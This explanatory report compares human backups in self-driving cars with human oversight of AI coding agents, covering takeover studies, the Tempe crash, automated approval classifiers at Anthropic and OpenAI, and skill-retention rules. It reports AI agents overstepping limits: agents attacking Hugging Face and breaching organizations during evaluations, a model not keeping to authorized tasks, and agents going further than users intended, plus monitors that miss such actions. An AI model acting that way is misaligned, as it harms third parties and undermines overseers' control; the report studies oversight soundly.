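Google removed the driver from its plan before its cars were ready to drive without one. According to Google's first public figures on takeovers, reported by Fortune (2016), its test drivers took manual control for safety reasons 69 times. Google replayed the incidents in a simulator and found that the driver had prevented the car from touching another object in 13 of them. Google's software would have been at fault in ten of those 13. Most of these incidents happened early on, and only five happened during the 370,000 miles driven in 11 months of 2015.

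Google kept relying on humans as a backup for years after Teller says it rejected them, and these figures show that they prevented collisions. But they were test drivers whose job was to watch the car, unlike the commuters, who just wanted to get to work.

In 2015 Google introduced a prototype without pedals or a steering wheel, which it hoped to turn into a business by 2020, according to Fortune (2015). Waymo opened its driverless service to the public in Phoenix in October 2020, eight years after the commuters' trial. In terms of the break-even formula, Google responded to a low recovery rate by requiring a much lower machine failure rate before launch. It never argued that the commuters were worse than no backup and that the 2012 car should therefore run alone.

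### Why Ford and Volvo planned to skip Level 3

In August 2016 Ford announced that in 2021 it would mass-produce a Level 4 car for ride-hailing services, with no steering wheel, brake or accelerator pedal, as Mobility Engineering's *Ford Promises Full-Autonomous Car in 2021* reported. Raj Nair, the company's technology chief, was unwilling to rely on drivers to take over at a moment's notice. "We don't yet know how to manage hand over back to the driver," he said, quoted in MacRumors' *Ford Announces Plans For Fully Autonomous Self-Driving Car By 2021* (2016).

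Six months later a Bloomberg story republished by Insurance Journal reported that Ford engineers had been dozing off while monitoring test cars. Ford had tried bells, buzzers, warning lights, vibrating seats and shaking steering wheels, and had put a second engineer in the car to watch the first. Nair pointed out that these were trained engineers, but said "it's human nature that you start trusting the vehicle more and more".

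Ford denied that its engineers had fallen asleep in self-driving test cars. *Ford Denies Report That Engineers Are Dozing In Self-Driving Test Cars* (Brzozowski, 2017) notes that the company did not address the report that it had installed alarms to keep them alert. In its statement, Ford accepted that high levels of automation could give drivers "a false sense of security" and make it hard for them to regain awareness and control. It also confirmed that it would not offer Level 3 automation, according to *Ford engineers falling asleep at the wheel* (ITS International, 2017).

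Ford also objected on commercial grounds. In tests it tracked drivers' eyes and faces to check that they were alert, and Nair complained that the car was "yelling at you all the time". The chief executive, Mark Fields, expected buyers to ask why they had paid extra for a car that still needed their attention.

Volvo objected to Level 3 mainly because a driver might have only a few seconds to take over in an emergency, as its chief executive, Håkan Samuelsson, told a conference in Brussels in 2017. "Volvo considers this Level 3 driving mode unsafe," he said in a company statement. He also thought Level 3 would leave it unclear who was liable. Volvo promised to introduce Level 4 cars in 2021 that would reach a safe state by themselves in an emergency, and said it would accept liability while the cars were driving themselves.

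Other companies disagreed. Audi planned a Level 3 system for traffic jams that would give drivers ten seconds to respond and then stop the car in its lane if they didn't. Honda and Nissan were preparing systems that would allow 30 seconds. Amnon Shashua of Mobileye, which supplied the technology to several carmakers, thought 30 seconds was long enough for a sleeping driver to wake up. Nidhi Kalra of the research organization RAND told a congressional hearing that Level 3 might increase crashes, but that there was not enough evidence to prohibit it.

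Volvo's plan to remove a duty from the driver also required adding parallel systems to the car. A Level 4 car needs them because no driver is there to act as the fallback, according to answers published by Robotics Law Journal (2017), apparently from Volvo itself. If the ordinary brakes fail in a Level 2 car, the driver is expected to respond, but engineers have to give a Level 4 car another way to stop.

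### How long does a takeover take?

Samuelsson said research showed that a driver doing something else needs two minutes or more to take over. In most experiments, drivers took over far sooner. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) pooled 129 studies, with 4,556 participants, of the time from an alarm or a hazard until the driver braked, steered or pressed a button. The average across 520 experimental conditions was 2.72 seconds. At 65 miles an hour, a car covers about 260 feet in that time.

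Average takeover times ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds across experimental conditions. The slowest average came from an experiment that gave drivers a 60-second countdown, so they had no reason to hurry. Drivers generally took longer when they had more time, by an average of 1.35 seconds between small and large time allowances. A long takeover time can therefore mean that the driver checked the mirrors and adjusted the seat first.

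Some of the delay comes from what the driver was doing. Holding a phone or another device added 1.33 seconds. Closed eyes added 1.19 seconds, although few studies tested this. An audible alarm cut the delay by about 1.4 seconds compared with a purely visual one.

These times measure when drivers touch the controls, not whether they know what is around them, so they do not show that ten seconds is safe. In some studies in the meta-analysis, drivers reacted quickly but dangerously, braking hard or steering sharply. Samuelsson may have been thinking of how long drivers take to become fully aware again, but he named no study. Arkansas Online (2017) describes research at Stanford in which most drivers interrupted during a smartphone game needed more than five seconds to regain control. Waymo cited a US government study in which some people took up to 17 seconds, long enough to travel more than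 a quarter of a mile on a highway.

Average response times are also a poor guide to crashes, which depend on the slowest drivers. Zhang and colleagues warn against using their results to decide how much time is safe. Their averages leave out people who never responded, and nearly all the studies used simulators. If a fleet of Level 3 cars made a million takeover requests a month and drivers responded in time to 99.9 percent of them, 1,000 requests would still not be answered in time. The outcome would then depend on whether the car could stop safely by itself. A Level 3 car that can always do so is close to Level 4.

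### A paid monitor in Tempe

Commuters have other things on their minds, but a person paid to watch the car can also fail as a backup. On the evening of 18 March 2018, a modified Volvo that Uber was testing killed a woman who was walking her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber relied on the operator in the driver's seat to intervene if the system failed, and the Volvo's own emergency braking did not work while Uber's computer was driving.

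The system detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact but never recognized her as a pedestrian or predicted her path, according to US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) findings reported by Bus & Motorcoach News. When it determined that a collision was imminent, it was too late for the system to avoid it. Video from inside the car showed that the operator had been looking down towards her phone.

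The NTSB concluded in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road. It also faulted Uber for poor risk assessment, weak oversight of its operators and a lack of adequate measures against automation complacency. Less than five months before the crash, Uber had gone from two people per test car to one, according to Fortune (2019), and its self-driving unit had neither a standalone safety division nor a formal safety plan. Bloomberg's account of Ford's engineers suggests that a second person does not guarantee attention, but one could have told the operator to put the phone away.

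Removing the human operator would not have saved the pedestrian, because the car would still have failed to recognize a person with a bicycle. A better machine or an attentive operator would have helped. Uber told investigators that its revised software would have identified the pedestrian and started braking more than four seconds before impact.

### The drivers had not forgotten how to drive

Google's volunteers drove to the freeway and merged by hand on the same trips where they stopped paying attention. The operator in Tempe had been in the car for about 19 minutes before the crash. Skills had little time to decay in either case, and nothing suggests that these people would have driven badly if they had been looking at the road. They were out of the loop, like the captain of flight 447 when he came back from his break.

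In the meta-analysis, drivers took over about a second faster the second time than the first, which hints that practice matters, and Zhang and colleagues recommend training drivers to take over. But these drivers were learning an unfamiliar task, so the result doesn't show whether people lose a skill they already have. People whose cars did nearly all their driving for ten years might well get worse at driving. This can't be tested with the Level 3 cars sold so far, because they drove themselves only on certain roads and usually at low speeds, so their owners still did plenty of driving.

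Google and Ford had trouble keeping their drivers attentive. A refresher course would not have helped, because the drivers already knew how to drive. Both companies looked for ways to hold drivers' attention, but Ford's attempts produced a car that kept reminding its driver to watch the road, and Ford doubted that anyone would buy one.

### Back to watching the road

The companies that dropped the driver from their plans then had to build cars that could drive themselves. In 2022 Ford withdrew its support from Argo AI, a driverless-car company in which it had promised to invest $1 billion. Ford argued that Level 2 and Level 3 systems would bring more benefits in the near term, according to techyes' *Ford thinks driver assist is a safer bet than driverless cars* (2022). In January 2026 it said it would introduce Level 3 in 2028, letting drivers take their hands and eyes off the road on certain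 highways (Claims Journal's *Ford Will Offer Its First Eyes-Off Driver-Assistance System in 2028* (2026)). Doug Field, who leads the work, talked to Reuters about pricing and laser sensors. He may also have an answer to Nair's handover problem, but people are no better at paying attention than they were in 2017.

Volvo's Level 4 cars did not arrive in 2021 either. A later chief executive, Jim Rowan, called true autonomous driving a "long, long way off" in an interview with carsales. He also dismissed the five levels as a "big myth" and recognized only two, hands on the wheel and hands off it.

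The carmakers that had trusted drivers with Level 3 have mostly pulled back too. Mercedes introduced Drive Pilot in 2021 and BMW followed two years later, but neither the new S-Class nor the revised 7 Series offers Level 3, according to Interia's *BMW i Mercedes wycofują się z flagowego projektu*. In the United States, Drive Pilot worked only on certain highways in California and Nevada, in clear daylight and at up to 40 miles an hour. Jacobs explains in *Mercedes is hitting pause on Level 3 hands-off driving, for now* that drivers had to buy the equipment and then pay $2,500 a year. Stellantis, which owns Chrysler, shelved a Level 3 system before selling it.

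BMW cited weak demand but is continuing development, according to *BMW Admits People Aren't Interested In Level 3 Autonomous Driving* (Padeanu, 2026). Mercedes said it did not want to offer a system with so little benefit to customers, and it expects to have a better one in a few years. Stellantis was worried about cost, technical difficulty and demand. None of these reasons was about drivers failing to take over. Other companies are still going ahead. General Motors plans an eyes-off system for 2028, and in December 2025 the Chinese government approved two Level 3 models, from Changan and Arcfox, for limited stretches of road.

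BMW and Mercedes are concentrating instead on more capable Level 2 systems, which work on more roads but require the driver to watch all the time, as Google's volunteers failed to do. These systems are cheaper to develop and leave the driver responsible for a crash. At Level 3 some of that responsibility moves to the carmaker, which then has to pay for more testing and accept more legal risk, as the Chinese technology outlet 快科技's *三大车企巨头集体撤退！L3自动驾驶要凉* (2026) points out. Carmakers therefore have a reason to keep the driver as backup even if the driver is bad at catching errors, because the driver can still be liable for them.

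### Cars with nobody in the driver's seat

Autohaus' *Autonome Auto-Zukunft* notes that robotaxis were spreading while Mercedes and BMW were withdrawing Level 3. Waymo carries passengers without a driver in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and other US cities, and Baidu does so in Wuhan and other Chinese cities.

Waymo's published crash record is good, though its own researchers did much of the measuring. In 2025 Kristofer Kusano and colleagues at Waymo compared crashes over 56.7 million driverless miles with estimates for human drivers in the same cities, and found 85 percent fewer crashes with suspected serious or worse injuries. The reinsurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, looked at insurance claims over 25.3 million miles and found 92 percent fewer injury claims than for human drivers. Outside data and a second company's involvement make the result more credible, but neither comparison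 is fully independent of Waymo. Neither covers enough miles to establish the risk of death, since US drivers have about one fatal accident for every 80 million miles.

Both studies compare the machine with a person driving alone. Testing whether a human backup would still help would require comparing Waymo's cars with the same cars carrying an attentive test driver, like those who prevented 13 collisions in Google's early figures. An 85 percent reduction is a strong case for replacing ordinary drivers and makes a backup less likely to be worth the cost, but it does not show that a backup would prevent no collisions.

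Robotaxis also still get help from people. When a Waymo car cannot determine, for instance, whether a lane is closed, it can request help from remote staff, who see its camera feeds and may suggest a route. Waymo says that the car stays in control and can reject the suggestion. Unlike the commuters of 2012, the remote staff do not have to watch an uneventful road or reach a brake pedal in time, because the car alerts them when it needs help and has to handle anything urgent alone. This fits Bainbridge's rule that machines should deal with the failures that leave a person no time to think.

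Remote staff have therefore taken over part of the driver's role as backup, but nobody is left to catch an urgent mistake that the car does not recognize. In San Francisco in October 2023, another vehicle knocked a pedestrian into the path of a robotaxi operated by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The robotaxi hit her and stopped. Its software then misjudged where the impact had been and pulled the car over, dragging her about 20 feet. A driver in the seat would probably have known that someone was under the car, but remote staff had no time to find out. General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis the following year.

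Remote staff can also get too many requests at once. When a power cut darkened traffic lights across San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's cars were supposed to treat each dark junction as a four-way stop. They crossed thousands of these junctions, but some cars first sent remote staff a request for confirmation. The requests came in faster than staff could answer them, leaving cars standing in the streets. A driver in each car would have been a poor backup on an ordinary day, but that evening each driver would have had only one junction to deal with.

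## Are people being removed from the supervision of AI agents for the same reason?

The reason is only partly the same. AI companies cite inattentive reviewers as a reason for letting software approve what AI agents do, but they hardly ever mention lost skill. Their other main reason is speed. Anthropic and OpenAI have both said that people approve their coding agents' requests without thinking properly, and that waiting for approval keeps the agents from working alone for long. Both now offer an automated check that handles most approvals.

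Some reviewers approve an agent's actions one at a time as it works, such as running a command that deletes files. Others read the agent's code before it goes into a product. Companies are automating code review as well, mainly because agents write more code than people can read.

### More code than people can read

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) reports that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all say AI writes at least three quarters of their new code. In *When AI builds itself* (2026), Anthropic says AI wrote over 80 percent of the code it merged in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. These are the companies' own figures, and they don't show how much of the code a person read before it went into use.

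Programmers usually submit a change as a *pull request*, which colleagues review before merging it into the shared code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 196,212 pull requests at a mid-sized software company. In June 2025 its technology chief told engineers to use AI to double the number of pull requests each merged. They reached that target in ten months. By April 2026 the company was producing 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025, but only 1.5 times as many people were reviewing them.

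| Share of pull requests | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| At least one person reviewed it | 89% | 68% |
| A person wrote a comment on it | about 39% | about 21% |
| A person approved it without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| An AI system reviewed it | about 19% | about 84% |

Together, these figures imply that people looked at about 2.4 times as many pull requests as before, while the number that no person looked at grew about ninefold. The typical reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, and most of the extra work went into approvals without comment.

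The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change fell slightly, which He and colleagues take as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. But engineers undo only the changes they know are bad, and fewer people were reading the code. The company also had a generous AI budget and many new projects, so it may have coped better than most companies.

*Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 24 developers and a survey of 2,590 at a large multinational software company. Of those who compared their work with the time before AI wrote much of the code, 56 percent found it harder to keep up with reviews, and 22 percent found it easier. Among reviewers, 47 percent said their reviews now fell short of what they wanted more often, and 19 percent said less often. Just over half said they had less patience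 and focus for review. One interviewee said that people submitting code "want an approval, they don't want a review".

Only 9 percent of the developers who received the survey answered it, and they were judging their own work. But they complained about volume, fatigue and authors who could not explain their own changes, and did not say they had forgotten how to read code. Those who used AI to help with reviews did not report less difficulty keeping up, perhaps because the busiest reviewers were the ones who turned to it.

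Half the survey's respondents said code review had become less useful for learning new ways to program, and 62 percent said it felt less like mentoring. If that continues, newcomers may never acquire the judgement that today's reviewers learned from colleagues, though the study did not measure that judgement.

Some companies have already taken people out of code review. Newman and colleagues quote the software company StrongDM's instructions to its agents: "Code must not be reviewed by humans." They do not report why the company adopted the rule, so it isn't evidence that its reviewers had become bad at their job.

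### Reviewers who check but miss the fault

Reviewers can miss faults even when they have time to look. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people completed six short programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct on two tasks, had a fault that made the supplied tests fail on another two, and had a fault that the tests did not detect on the last two. The participants knew that code could pass the tests and still be wrong.

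They fixed 28 of the 71 silent faults with a usable result, or 39 percent. In 34 of the 43 cases where they failed, they rated their confidence in the code at four or five out of five.

Participants did some checking beyond the required tests in 65 of the 71 cases, but often those checks could not have exposed the fault. On one task the agent had to add up a customer's charges, and its code ignored refunds. Running the supplied example again would never show this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the total should be zero. Participants produced evidence that exposed the fault in 35 cases, understood it in 30 of those, and then fixed the fault in 26. They fixed two more faults by other means.

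Programming skill seemed to help. Beginners fixed 17 percent of the silent faults, intermediate programmers 39 percent and advanced programmers 57 percent, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference, so practice at delegating work may not make up for being unable to do it. These results are a reason to worry about skill decay, but they don't measure it, because the researchers compared different people at one time.

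Seeing the agent fail made participants more careful, though possibly not for long. They fixed 12 of 24 silent faults that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. Only six people were in the second group, so the difference may be much smaller than it looks. The recovery rate also varied from 8 to 75 percent between tasks, and nobody in the study had to work with the code afterwards, so 39 percent is not a reliable estimate of the recovery rate of professional reviewers.

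Mitchell and colleagues argue that overseeing agents erodes the abilities it requires, and they describe how the agent could make this worse. Developers often train AI systems on people's reactions. A tired reviewer may approve a plan because its summary is short and confident. If developers count that approval as a success, training will favour short, confident summaries, which make the next reviewer less likely to look closely. The recovery rate could then fall even though no reviewer had forgotten anything. This mechanism is plausible, but it is still a hypothesis.

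They also answer the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. A search engine returns results for a person to judge, but an agent takes actions, and the person has to follow a long plan while it runs. In *Looks Fine to Me*, people who often delegated work to agents were no better at catching faults, which gives this answer a little support.

### Why Claude Code stopped asking

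Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked the user before it changed a file or ran a command. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026), this meant nobody could start a large task and walk away. In March 2026 the company introduced auto mode, in which a classifier (a separate AI model) decides whether each risky action may go ahead. If the classifier blocks an action, the agent usually looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

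Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that new sessions on individual and team plans would start in auto mode from 14 August, unless the user had chosen another mode. Anthropic reported that users approved 97 percent of requests and took this as a sign that many were clicking by reflex.

The approval rate is weak evidence of that, because even a perfect reviewer would approve nearly everything if most requests were harmless. The same users rejected 39 percent of the plans Claude Code showed them, which is more telling. They were willing to say no when they had something substantial to judge, although plans may also deserve rejection more often than single commands.

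Anthropic's experiment is better evidence. A research company had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks, and partway through, each tester saw a clearly dangerous command in place of an ordinary approval request. Of the testers, 143 (13.6 percent) refused it. The classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89 percent).

The testers refused about 17 percent of dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5 percent after 50 or more requests. An afternoon is too short for a professional skill to decay, so this looks like the fading attention that Mackworth found in his watchers.

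The results also suggest that an ordinary user would add little as a backup to the classifier. Of the 116 dangerous commands the classifier let through, the testers had refused only six, or about 5 percent.

But the testers worked in an environment built for the study and had nothing of their own to lose. A developer who risked deleting a customer's database might read more carefully. Anthropic also sells the product that did well.

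An earlier account, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, was more cautious. The classifier missed 17 percent of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone further than its user wanted. Anthropic wrote that the classifier was a substantial improvement for people who had switched off all approval requests, but "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully approved every action. Anthropic has since strengthened the classifier but still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to working systems themselves.

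Anthropic compared the classifier mainly with inattentive users, who correspond to the neglected backup in the earlier arithmetic. That comparison is reasonable for choosing a default setting, because most users won't carefully review every command, but it doesn't show that the classifier is better than a person who pays attention.

Speed was at least as important to Anthropic's customers. Vorwerck (2026), in *Running auto mode in production*, reports that in auto mode Claude Code works nine times longer between interruptions. An engineer at Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, left an agent running from 10 p.m. to 5 a.m. and found three pull requests waiting. An engineer at the software company Gusto goes back to checking each action by hand when he works on production systems. Anthropic chose these customers to promote its product, but their reasons are believable, and none of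 them said that programmers had lost their skills.

### OpenAI's automatic reviewer

OpenAI gave similar reasons for Auto-review, which it released in April 2026 for its coding agent, Codex. Codex can act freely inside a *sandbox*, a restricted area of the computer, but needs approval to do anything outside it. A separate agent can now give that approval, as the company's researchers explain in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026).

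They said frequent requests for approval had made users less safe. Some users switched off the restrictions, some wrote rules so broad that almost any command could run, and others approved commands they did not fully understand because of "lack of expertise, reviewer fatigue, or both". They also thought it absurd for a team of agents to stop every few minutes and wait for a person.

In an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions, 720 would have needed a person's approval under the old arrangement. The automatic reviewer approved 713 and refused seven. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the refusals and stopped to ask the user after three. OpenAI describes the change in its documentation as "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant", because the sandbox's limits stay the same. This is an accurate description of the rules, but an agent that rarely has to wait for approval will do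 much more in a day.

To test whether the reviewer was too strict, Trębacz and colleagues ran it on requests that users had approved, and it approved 99.1 percent of them. That agreement would be weak evidence of safety if users had approved requests without reading them, so the researchers tested safety separately, on artificial cases. The reviewer refused 90.3 percent of the cases in which an agent went further than the user intended. The researchers warned that the reviewer did not guarantee security and would not protect against a model that hid its intentions.

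"Lack of expertise" is the closest either company comes to giving lost skill as a reason. But many people who use coding agents never learned to judge such commands, so they may have had no skill to lose.

| Change | Inattention | Lack of skill | Speed or volume |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic lets a classifier approve actions | Yes | No | Yes |
| OpenAI lets an agent approve actions outside the sandbox | Yes | Yes, but not skill decay | Yes |
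| The company that He and colleagues studied moves code review to AI | No reason given | No reason given | Yes, as the researchers explain it |

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI gave lower wages as a reason. The user who clicks "approve" is usually a programmer with other work to do, so an automated check saves their time without removing a job.

### What the companies did after their agents broke in

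Both companies had serious failures in 2026. In July, OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. METR, which evaluates AI systems, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026) that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files and about 700 had joined the attack. The attack ended on 13 July. OpenAI concluded on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).

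One person, however skilled, would need about 194 hours to read 70,000 messages at ten seconds each. The agents were running in a test, so the attack is poor evidence about whether users should approve a coding agent's commands. But it counts against any argument for full automation that assumes the agents can be relied on without supervision.

Anthropic disclosed at the end of July that its models had breached three organizations during badly configured tests (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, 2026).

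OpenAI and Anthropic first responded by giving their agents less autonomy, at least for a while. OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks and held back its largest planned training run until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

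OpenAI went further in September, after more incidents. It announced that it was pausing training of its latest models and would resume only when it was confident in additional safeguards, the Associated Press reported in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites...* (2026). It also shelved the public release of a model that had not reliably kept to its authorized tasks, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

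Both companies also committed in September to having outside evaluators work inside the company, as ANI reported in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development...* (2026). Such evaluators could find problems that employees overlook, but none of these steps returns people to approving each action.

Anthropic continued to automate more of the checking of customers' agents. It made auto mode the default in Claude Code two weeks after disclosing the three breaches, and on 22 October it said it would do the same in most of its Claude apps. Arguably the two situations should be treated differently, because a customer's coding session is usually less dangerous than a test of hacking ability. But Bodkin and colleagues point out that the incidents involved models the companies had not released. Rules that apply only when a model is released would not have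 covered them.

### Many small handovers

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose their influence over society without any AI system seizing power. Economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they depend on people's work, consent and attention. As AI systems take over more of what people contribute, these institutions have less reason to serve people. Each handover can be sensible for whoever makes it, because a company that keeps slower human workers may lose business to one that does not. Losses of influence in one area can also spread to another, for example if companies that employ hardly anyone use their wealth to influence laws.

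The supervision of AI agents has some features of this process. A user turns on auto mode to avoid clicking all day, and a company sends code to an AI reviewer because its engineers can't keep up. Each decision is easy to defend, and neither the user nor the company decided that humans in general should stop understanding the software they depend on.

Something similar may be happening inside the AI companies. Bodkin and colleagues quote the OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam as saying that human researchers are "losing the ability and the will" to take ownership of research done by models, and that he barely looks at raw code himself. Anthropic said that its AI led 26 percent of its research and development work in August 2026. By its definition of "led", a person still supervises the work and approves the results, but Bodkin and colleagues note that a person can approve results without understanding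 them.

A critic can reply that people delegate all the time without losing control. A company's owner does not approve every email an employee sends. Trębacz and colleagues hope people will eventually be able to trust agents with the same permissions as employees. If agents reliably did what people wanted, citizens could also use them to monitor companies and governments, and might gain influence. The users who approved 97 percent of single actions but rejected 39 percent of plans were still deciding what they wanted the agent to do.

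This reply is convincing for a programmer who can switch auto mode off at any time, but less convincing for society as a whole, because an agent that faithfully serves a company may still help that company at other people's expense. Kulveit and colleagues worry about the combined effect of many such agents, and making each one obedient to its user would not be enough to address that worry.

The reply also assumes that people can take the work back if delegation goes badly. An owner who distrusts an employee can hire another or ask someone to check the accounts. But if researchers can no longer follow their agents' code, they will have to ask another AI system to check it and will have trouble judging whether that system is right.

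## Can operators' skills be kept up, and who requires it?

Organizations can keep operators in practice if they pay for it, but the practice has to resemble the failures the operators will face. US regulators require reactor operators and airline pilots to get some practice. The rules for reactor operators are more thorough because they combine a minimum number of shifts with regular practice of emergencies. The EU's AI Act will require competent people to oversee high-risk AI systems, but it does not require them to practise.

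### Seven shifts a quarter

A US reactor operator needs a personal licence, which lasts six years and covers only one plant. The *Licenses* subpart of the Code of Federal Regulations requires operators to work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts each calendar quarter to keep their licence active. That is 56 to 60 hours, or about a ninth of a full-time job. Operators who fall short must work 40 hours under a licensed colleague's direction before they can resume licensed duties. Those hours must include a complete plant tour and the procedures for handing over a shift.

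The shifts help operators stay familiar with their plant, but someone who watches a reactor run steadily for 56 hours gets no practice at starting it or dealing with a failure. A separate requalification programme covers those skills. It runs in cycles of no more than two years, with a written examination and an annual operating test. Every year, operators on the standard programme practise starting up and shutting down the reactor, controlling the feedwater by hand, and dealing with a loss of coolant or electrical power. They practise other problems, such as control rods that won't move, every two years. They can use a simulator for exercises they cannot do at the plant.

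This is close to what Bainbridge wanted, with time at the real controls and a simulator for rare events. But a plant can replace the standard list of exercises with a programme based on its own analysis of the job, if the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) approves. The regulation also does not tie its minimum of seven shifts to a measured rate of forgetting, so that minimum may be higher or lower than operators need.

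### Three takeoffs and landings

The *Pilot qualification* section of the Code of Federal Regulations requires US airline pilots to have made at least three takeoffs and landings within the past 90 days in the type of aircraft they are to fly. Those made in a sufficiently realistic simulator count. Pilots who miss the minimum must make three more under a check pilot's supervision, including a takeoff with a simulated engine failure and an instrument approach in the lowest visibility the airline may fly in. The check pilot can ask for more manoeuvres and must certify that the pilot is proficient.

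Pilots whose landing practice lapses therefore get harder practice than this rule requires of those who stay current, though all airline pilots also have regular training and checks. Flying's *Do airline crews have the same recency requirements as GA pilots?* describes renewing landing practice in the simulator as a routine chore for relief pilots on international flights. Many domestic pilots also had to do it during the pandemic.

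The rule would not have revealed the pilot's lack of practice on Air France 447. The pilot flying had made 16 landings in six months, an average of about eight per 90 days and well above the US minimum. But he had no in-flight training in flying by hand at high altitude, which the rule doesn't cover.

### Encouraging pilots to fly by hand

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) safety alert *Manual Flight Operations* (January 2013) reported that pilots were making more manual handling errors and encouraged airlines to include hand-flying in ordinary flights as well as training. It suggested doing this when workload was low and outside the high-altitude airspace where aircraft fly only 1,000 feet apart vertically. Airlines have to use the autopilot there, so pilots can rarely practise hand-flying at the altitude where flight 447 got into trouble, except in a simulator.

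The alert was voluntary. Auditors then visited nine randomly chosen airlines for the Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General's *Enhanced FAA Oversight Could Reduce Hazards* (2016). Only two had analysed how much their pilots used the autopilot. FAA officials estimated that pilots used automation 90 percent of the time, but said no industry-wide analysis supported the figure. The FAA had not found out whether its alert had increased hand-flying.

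Two of the nine airlines discouraged hand-flying in normal conditions. One limited it to "low-threat" environments, which sounds like the FAA's advice, but its managers said their pilots rarely or never flew in them. None of the airlines' initial simulator programmes specified how much time pilots should spend flying by hand. A pilot who conducted evaluations for the FAA said most pilots being evaluated "turn on the autopilot as soon as they can", because that leaves less room for mistakes. Pilots can therefore pass these tests of manual skill partly by using the autopilot.

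Even an accurate count of hand-flying could mislead, because pilots often steer by hand while the automatic throttle controls the speed and the flight director shows them where to steer. The auditors cited a 2010 Flight Safety Foundation study of 30 experienced airline pilots, 80 percent of whom said they typically flew by hand below 10,000 feet. When they flew with only basic instruments, their average scores ranged from 2.4 to 3.2 on a five-point scale, below the FAA's standard of 4. The study suggests that hand-flying with the automatic throttle and flight director may not prepare pilots to fly without them, though it does not prove that these pilots had once flown better.

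The FAA told the auditors that a training rule it had issued in 2013 already dealt with manual skills. Airlines had until 2019 to comply. The rule added training in hand-flown arrivals and departures, and in handling stalls and the loss of reliable airspeed, the two problems that flight 447's pilots had failed to handle. The auditors left their recommendation open because the FAA had not explained how it knew the new exercises would be enough.

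In November 2022 the FAA issued broader guidance, *Flightpath Management* (2022), which covers manual flying, managing automated systems and monitoring. *New Guidance for Flight Path Management* (Werfelman, 2022) reported that the draft suggested more opportunities to fly by hand. The practices in the guidance are only recommended, so airlines still have a lot of discretion. European airlines' policies have varied just as much. According to EASA, the European Union's aviation regulator, some airlines required full automation except during takeoff and landing, while others encouraged pilots to switch it off whenever possible below a certain altitude.

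### Which remedies work?

The evidence for simulators is good in some fields. Gan and Gan cite a 2011 meta-analysis in medical education, in which simulation with deliberate practice taught specific clinical skills better than traditional training did. But they caution that designed exercises may not cover the range of cases people meet in routine work. The meta-analysis was also about teaching skills rather than keeping them up for years.

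Predictable exercises can also teach pilots to recognize the exercise. The auditors describe a 2013 NASA study in which airline pilots faced abnormal events, some scripted as they commonly are in training and others less predictable. The study found that responses learned in training may not carry over well to real flights. Flight 447's copilots had recently practised handling a loss of airspeed readings, but the failure in the simulator looked different from the real one. An airline could make its simulator sessions more useful without lengthening them by varying the failures and not announcing them.

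Short periods of manual work can make people more attentive. In a 1996 experiment by Parasuraman, Mustapha Mouloua and Robert Molloy, people monitored an automated engine display while doing two other tasks. Some had to take over the engine task for ten minutes partway through. After the automation resumed, they detected more of its failures than people who had never taken over. Ten minutes is too short to rebuild a lost skill, so the benefit probably came from paying closer attention. This remedy takes little time, but the experiment does not show whether it would still work after two years on the job.

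People also make better use of the machine when they judge a case before seeing its answer. In the comparison across ten datasets described earlier, combining such independent judgements was more accurate than giving people the AI's advice first. In a 2021 experiment, Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested designs that made people think before accepting an AI's advice, for instance by making them decide first. People relied less on wrong advice with these designs than when the advice simply came with an explanation. But they gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced this reliance most, so staff may switch such designs off if their employer lets them choose.

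Neither study measured whether judging first preserves skill over several years. A hospital could limit the time spent on judging first by having its doctors read only a random tenth of the scans unaided. Those readings would also show how well the doctors do without the machine.

Planted errors can train people as well as test them. In a 2007 laboratory study, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had people search for targets that appeared in only 1 or 2 percent of images. People missed many of the targets, but missed fewer after short sessions with frequent targets and feedback on every answer. The researchers thought this was mainly because people had become more willing to report a target, not because they saw better. This willingness usually leads to more false alarms too, so an organization that counts only the errors its reviewers catch will overestimate the benefit.

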